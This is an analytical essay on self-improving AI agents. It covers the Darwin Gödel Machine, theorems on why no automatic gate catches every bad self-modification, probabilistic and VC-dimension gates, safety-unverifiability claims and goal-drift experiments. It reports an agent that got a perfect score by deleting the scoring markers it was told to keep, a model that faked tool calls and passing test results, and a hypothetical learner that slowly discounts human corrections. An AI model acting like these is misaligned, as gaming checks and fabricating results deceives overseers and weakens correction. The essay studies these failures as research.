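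The archive thus keeps some changes for the worse, because a weaker version may lead to a stronger one later. The ancestry of the best agent on SWE-bench includes two such setbacks. SWE-bench consists of problems from real Python projects, while the other test, Polyglot, covers several programming languages. These are the scores after 80 rounds:

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, sample of tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
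| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

One would expect a gap between the best agent's two Polyglot results, because the agent was chosen by test score. The highest scorer among many agents on 50 tasks is likely to be lucky as well as good, and the luck doesn't carry over to other tasks. But most of the improvement did carry over. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the language model for a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent 59.5 per cent. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which had played no part in its development. In a comparison run, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improved agents never improved others, and progress soon levelled off.

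SWE-bench has turned out to be faulty. The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked to make sure the tasks were solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that at least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The score of 50 per cent is therefore a poor measure of absolute ability. The comparison between the first and the best agent is less affected, because both used the same language model and faced the same tests. However, the best agent was selected by those tests, so some of its improvement may be in passing faulty tests rather than in solving problems.

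The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which alters its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which extends its tools while it works on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a version by the success of all its descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and a newer system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

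Other designs do more to detect what a change might break. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. HarnessX checks whether a new version fails tasks that the old one solved. MOSS, a system for agents in everyday use, tests changes against failures that users have run into, asks the user for approval, and restores the old version if the new one fails its health checks.

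### A perfect score without a solution

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a different objective, which was to stop the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet from making up tool calls. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result instead of calling the tool. One log lists six software tests as passed, although the model had run none of them.

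To score an agent, the researchers' program placed markers in the record of every real tool call. If those markers turned up in the model's own text, the model had imitated a call. Agents could earn up to 2 points for avoiding imitation and using real tools. One agent reached 1.67 with honest methods, such as deleting imaginary calls from the output. Another reached 2.0 after two changes to the code. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the scoring program could no longer detect the tool calls that the model still invented.

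The researchers saw this kind of cheating even though they had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they saw it more often when they left the functions visible. The scoring formula stayed the same throughout, but satisfying it no longer achieved what the designers wanted, as with the hospital robot that put green labels on warm vaccine.

### Why no gate is perfect

Better tests would have caught that agent. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic gate could catch every bad change without blocking good ones. Their gate V takes the code of the current program p and of a candidate q, and always halts with a decision to accept or reject q. A test suite, a reward model and an automated reviewer all fit this description.

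They use a very simple measure of quality. A program's true score J is 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise J is 0. The candidate q is an improvement over p if J(q) > J(p). The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. No gate that always halts is both:

1. Let p be a program that outputs 0 on input 0, so J(p) = 0.
2. Let q be a program that, on input 0, runs V on the pair p and q. It outputs 0 if V accepts q, and 1 if V rejects q. Such a q exists by Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own code.
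3. Since V always halts, q always produces an output.
4. Suppose V accepts q. Then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0, so V has accepted a candidate that is no improvement. V is not sound.
5. Suppose V rejects q. Then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1, so V has rejected an improvement. V is not complete.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and takes at least two values, one better than the other. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, established that no program can decide whether other programs' behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem nearly restates this result. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that exploits the gate.

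The candidate q resembles the liar sentence but produces no contradiction. It is an ordinary program with one definite output, and the gate is wrong about it. A contradiction would arise only if a perfect gate existed, so the argument shows that none does. Logicians call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no program answers every instance of it correctly. Undecidability limits what programs can do, but it does not make a theory inconsistent. A consistent theory can prove the theorem about gates, and the paper comes with a version of it in Lean.

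The argument depends largely on the requirement that the gate always halts. Without it, a gate could judge a candidate q against this particular p by running q on input 0 and accepting it if it outputs 1. This procedure accepts every improvement and nothing else, but it never finishes on a candidate that runs forever. If q runs this procedure on itself, the procedure runs q, which starts the procedure again, and so on without end. Then q never outputs anything, so it is not an improvement, and the procedure correctly never accepts it.

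A gate can also stay sound if it is allowed to reject good changes. A gate that rejects everything is sound but useless. The Gödel machine is a more useful example, because it accepts a change only with a proof, and it is sound as long as its axioms are true. However, every gate of this type misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list all the pairs for which a fixed theory proves that q improves on p, but no program can list all the pairs for which q does improve on p, because that would require listing the programs that never output 1, including those that run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many pairs, one could add them to its list by hand and complete it, which is impossible.

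### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

Moser and colleagues also prove that no search program can return an improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, even if it can examine the code of the program that generates the list. This task is less demanding than judging every candidate correctly, and it may be all that self-improvement needs. They construct a generator whose first proposal, q, runs the search program on the generator's own list. If the search returns q, then q outputs 0; otherwise it outputs 1. Every other proposal is the old program p.

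If the search returns q, then q is no better than p. If it returns p or nothing, then q is better than p and the search has missed it. These are the only possibilities, because the search must always halt and must choose from the list.

Randomness does not get around the first theorem. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts, and accepts each improvement with probability at least 2/3 and anything else with probability at most 1/3. The gate can use only finitely many coin sequences on q, so a deterministic program could try them all and calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts q. If the program accepted q exactly when this probability was at least 1/2, it would be a perfect deterministic gate, which the first theorem rules out.

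Hiding the gate's code helps in practice, because someone who does not know the code cannot write the q that defeats it. But such a q still exists, so the gate has no guarantee that covers all candidates. A candidate's author may also learn enough from the gate's decisions to predict them. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always halts. How well people would judge the changes remains an open question.

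### Tests with a time limit

Real test suites set time limits. With such a limit, a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. If the number of proposals and the time for generating each one are also limited, a search program can run every proposal for T steps and return the first improvement, if there is one. Moser and colleagues prove that this search is sound and never misses an improvement within its limits. The self-referential candidate now scores 0 because it has to run the whole search before it answers, which takes more than T steps.

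The guarantee applies to the score within the time limit, not to the true score. The difference can grow over repeated updates, and a chain of programs in the same paper shows how. Take six tasks. Each program solves some within the limit, solves others correctly but too slowly, and fails the rest:

| Program | Solved in time (test score) | Solved too slowly | Failed | Solved in all (true score) |
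|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update replaces two slow successes with one fast success and one failure. This raises the test score by one, so the gate accepts the update, but it lowers the true score by one. With 2k tasks, the test score climbs from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. None of these programs refers to itself or to the gate, and none has to be written by an adversary.

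This chain is a constructed example and doesn't show how often real systems drift this way. It starts from a program that solves everything but scores zero on the test, which few engineers would accept as a starting point. But the conditions it needs are common. The Darwin Gödel Machine also ran under a strict time limit, so an update could have removed the ability to find slow, correct solutions without lowering the score. A designer can detect this loss by periodically retesting with a longer limit. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast drift can grow if the program that proposes updates adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

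### A gate that is probably right

Cai and colleagues accept a small, known chance of error instead of requiring certainty. They study agents whose language model stays fixed while everything around it may change, including prompts, code and tools. An agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 on each task, and an update counts as good if it raises the expected reward over all the tasks that users bring.

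Their gate separates the current agent's failures from its successes. Suppose the agent fails 40 per cent of the time. A candidate does better where the agent failed, which adds 0.10 to the overall expected reward. Where the agent succeeded, the candidate's expected reward differs by 0.05 on average. Even if all of that difference is loss, the overall gain is at least

0.10 − 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.07.

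The gate estimates these quantities from a sample of tasks, subtracts an allowance for sampling error, and accepts the candidate if the result is still positive. This keeps the probability of adopting a change that is not an improvement below a bound the designer can calculate. The bounds add up over a series of updates, so with a bound of 0.1 per cent for each of 50 updates, the chance of one or more bad adoptions is at most 5 per cent. If there are no bad adoptions, the guaranteed gains accumulate, provided that the users' tasks and the reward stay the same and the designer collects fresh data about each newly adopted agent.

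This result does not conflict with the theorem about randomised gates, because this gate may reject good changes and must reject all of them once the agent is good enough. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95 per cent of tasks and has an expected reward of 0.95, and the gate allows an average change of 0.04 on earlier successes, with a total sampling allowance of 0.02. The gate can approve further progress only while the expected reward is below 1 − 0.95 × 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.942, so this agent is already past the limit. A gate that measures each candidate's actual losses can approve improvements beyond this limit, but smaller gains may take more tests to confirm.

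The guarantee also assumes that the reward correctly measures success. If the reward came from a scoring program that an agent could fool by removing markers, the gate would report with high confidence that the agent had improved.

### How far a learner may change itself

An agent that changes itself may also damage its ability to learn from data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows when this happens for an agent that learns to sort examples into two classes. The agent chooses a rule from a family of rules and may replace the family with a larger one.

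The relevant measure of a family's size is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of examples for which the family contains a rule for each possible labelling. Rules on a number line of the form "positive above some threshold" have VC dimension 1, because they can label a single point either way but can't label the left of two points positive and the right one negative. Rules that use the sign of a polynomial of degree d have VC dimension d + 1. With degree 10, some rule fits any labels on 11 different points, even labels chosen by coin toss, so a perfect fit to 11 points is no evidence that the rule will work on new ones.

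A family of rules is learnable if some method, given enough examples, will probably find a rule almost as good as the best in the family, and if the number of examples needed does not depend on how the data are distributed. By a classical theorem, a family is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Wang and colleagues apply this theorem to the union of all the families the agent can reach by modifying itself. The agent keeps its guarantee of learnability if and only if this union has finite VC dimension.

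A problem can become unlearnable even when each family is small and each change looks good. A family with a single rule has VC dimension 0, but an agent that can move through an endless series of such families may be able to reach a rule for every labelling of any number of points. An agent that raises the degree of its polynomials whenever that improves the fit to its data can leave the learnable region if nothing limits the degree. Moving the agent to a machine with a fixed, finite memory can also make a learnable problem unlearnable.

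The paper proposes a gate with two conditions. A new family must lie within a fixed larger family of limited VC dimension, which the designer chooses before looking at the validation data, a separate set of examples for checking rules. And the new rule's error on those data must be lower than the old rule's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely difference between the true error and the validation error of any rule in the larger family, and τ is a safety margin. The two conditions ensure real progress by a short calculation:

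1. The true error of the new rule is at most its validation error plus ε.
2. By the second condition, that is at most the old rule's validation error minus ε and minus τ.
3. The old rule's validation error is at most its true error plus ε.
4. So the true error of the new rule is at most that of the old rule minus τ.

The gate can therefore accept only a limited number of changes. If the agent starts with an error of 30 per cent, the best rule in the larger family has an error of 10 per cent, and τ is 1 per cent, the limit is 20.

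The agent must not be able to change the gate, or at least any change must preserve the limit on the VC dimension. Otherwise an agent that gains from larger families has a reason to weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem of protecting it. The theorem describes the worst case over all possible distributions of data, so an agent beyond the boundary may still learn well from the data it encounters. The theorem also assumes that the data come from one unchanging source, which is unlikely for an agent whose actions change its surroundings.

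An agent can remain an excellent learner while pursuing something its designers never wanted, so learnability is different from keeping a goal. But it does affect whether the designers can correct the agent. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a hypothetical learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, but gradually gives the corrections less weight. Each correction changes the learner less than the one before, and ordinary tests don't reveal this because it continues to perform well.

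### Can anyone certify safety before the next change?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that no algorithm can determine, from the fact that a general self-modifying system is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change. Lasting safety certificates would then be possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

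In the formal model, a fixed procedure Φ turns the code x of any program into the code Φ(x) of its successor. Each behaviour counts as either safe or unsafe. The theorem concerns the set of programs that are safe both before and after the change, or unsafe both before and after. If membership in this set depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs belong while others don't, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide which programs belong.

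To apply Rice's theorem, Gumbau Mezquita assumes that two programs with the same behaviour always have successors with the same behaviour. Systems that edit their own code do not generally meet this condition, because the same edit, such as replacing line 40, can have different effects on two programs that behaved alike. The proof also assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe, which suits a requirement such as "always answers" but not one such as "never sends a harmful command". This second assumption is easy to drop, because Rice's theorem requires only one behaviour whose status survives the change and one whose status does not.

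A larger problem is that the theorem does not imply the claim about systems already known to be safe, as the paper's own example shows. Call a program safe if it produces an output for every input, and let Φ remove its outputs for all inputs except 0. A safe program then always becomes unsafe, and an unsafe program stays unsafe because it still lacks outputs. Deciding whether a program's status stays the same is thus as hard as deciding whether it is unsafe now, which no algorithm can do in general. But the undecidability comes entirely from the difficulty of classifying the current program. If we already know that it is safe, we also know that its successor is unsafe.

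The conclusion does hold for other procedures. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 0, and its successor gives, on each input n, the output the old program would give on n + 1. Even if we know that the old program is safe, its successor is safe only if the old program outputs 0 on input 1. No algorithm can decide that for every program, since the old program might run forever on that input. So some self-modifying systems are unpredictable in the future even when they are safe today, but the theorem doesn't show that all changing systems are.

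The theorem also requires that Φ make at least one safe program unsafe, which a gate can prevent. The theorem prover Milawa replaces its proof checker with a more powerful one only after proving that every statement the new checker accepts will be provable. Its behaviour changes with every replacement, but the relevant safety property is certain in advance. The drawback is that Milawa rejects changes it cannot prove safe, as the theorem about gates would suggest. A system can therefore stay safe by restricting its changes, without having to stop changing.

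### Does a self-modifying system remain the same system?

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, instead questions whether a system that can change everything about itself still has an identity that a goal could belong to. He represents a system's possible states as directions in a space. An update U moves the system from state to state, and a projector Π picks out a group of states that share some feature. The update preserves the feature if applying U and then Π gives the same result as applying Π and then U. On this account, a system keeps its identity over time only if the update preserves some feature.

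Another operation, D, tells the system's basic features apart, and the system builds its description of itself from D. Perrier defines strong self-modification as an update that preserves none of the basic features. He concludes that such a system in general has no unconditional identity and compares it to a system-wide liar paradox.

A system with four states is enough to test the conclusion. Suppose a robot either stores vaccine or sells it, and does so in a day mode or a night mode:

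- State 1: stores, day
- State 2: stores, night
- State 3: sells, day
- State 4: sells, night

An update that swaps state 1 with state 2, and state 3 with state 4, preserves none of the four states, so it counts as strong self-modification if these are the basic features. But a robot that stores vaccine by day still stores it by night, so the feature "stores vaccine", which covers states 1 and 2, survives every update. This feature is also compatible with the operation D and with a self-description built from it, which is all that Perrier requires for unconditional identity. His definition of strong self-modification therefore does not rule out a lasting identity or a lasting goal.

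If a stricter definition required an update to preserve no feature at all, however broad, the loss of identity would follow, but only because the definition already contained it. The comparison with the liar is also loose. The liar sentence leads to a contradiction in classical logic, while the corresponding condition for a self-modifying system is only that updating the system and then describing it gives a different result from describing it and then applying the update to the description. Many pairs of operations depend on their order without causing a contradiction, such as doubling a number and adding 1 to it.

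The argument also does not apply to existing systems. Perrier says that the Darwin Gödel Machine falls short of strong self-modification because part of its structure stays fixed. He presents the result as a warning about superintelligence, which he assumes would have to be able to change every part of itself. But an agent that benefits from keeping its utility function has a reason not to change it, even if it can.

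### Goal drift in language-model agents

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents stick to a goal over a long task. Each agent worked in a simulated stock-trading environment and had an explicit goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its input. The researchers then exposed the agent to pressure towards competing objectives and measured how far its actions departed from the original goal.

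The most reliable agent was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software. In the hardest setting, it kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. All the models drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the input as the input became longer. The models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how much current agents drift.

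These results concern the agents' behavior. The goal stayed unchanged in the system prompt, and the agents did not change their own programs. A language model computes its next words from learned numbers, and its actions do not have to follow from axioms by rules of inference. It therefore has no theory that could be consistent or inconsistent in the logician's sense. An agent may write two contradictory sentences, but this does not lead to explosion, in which every statement can be derived from a contradiction.

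The drift also differs from what a contradiction would cause. Once a theory contains a contradiction, every action has a proof, however short the history. The agents' drift varied with the model and the length of the input. Testing whether learning makes a formal system inconsistent would require examining a system with axioms and looking for a sentence that it both proves and refutes.
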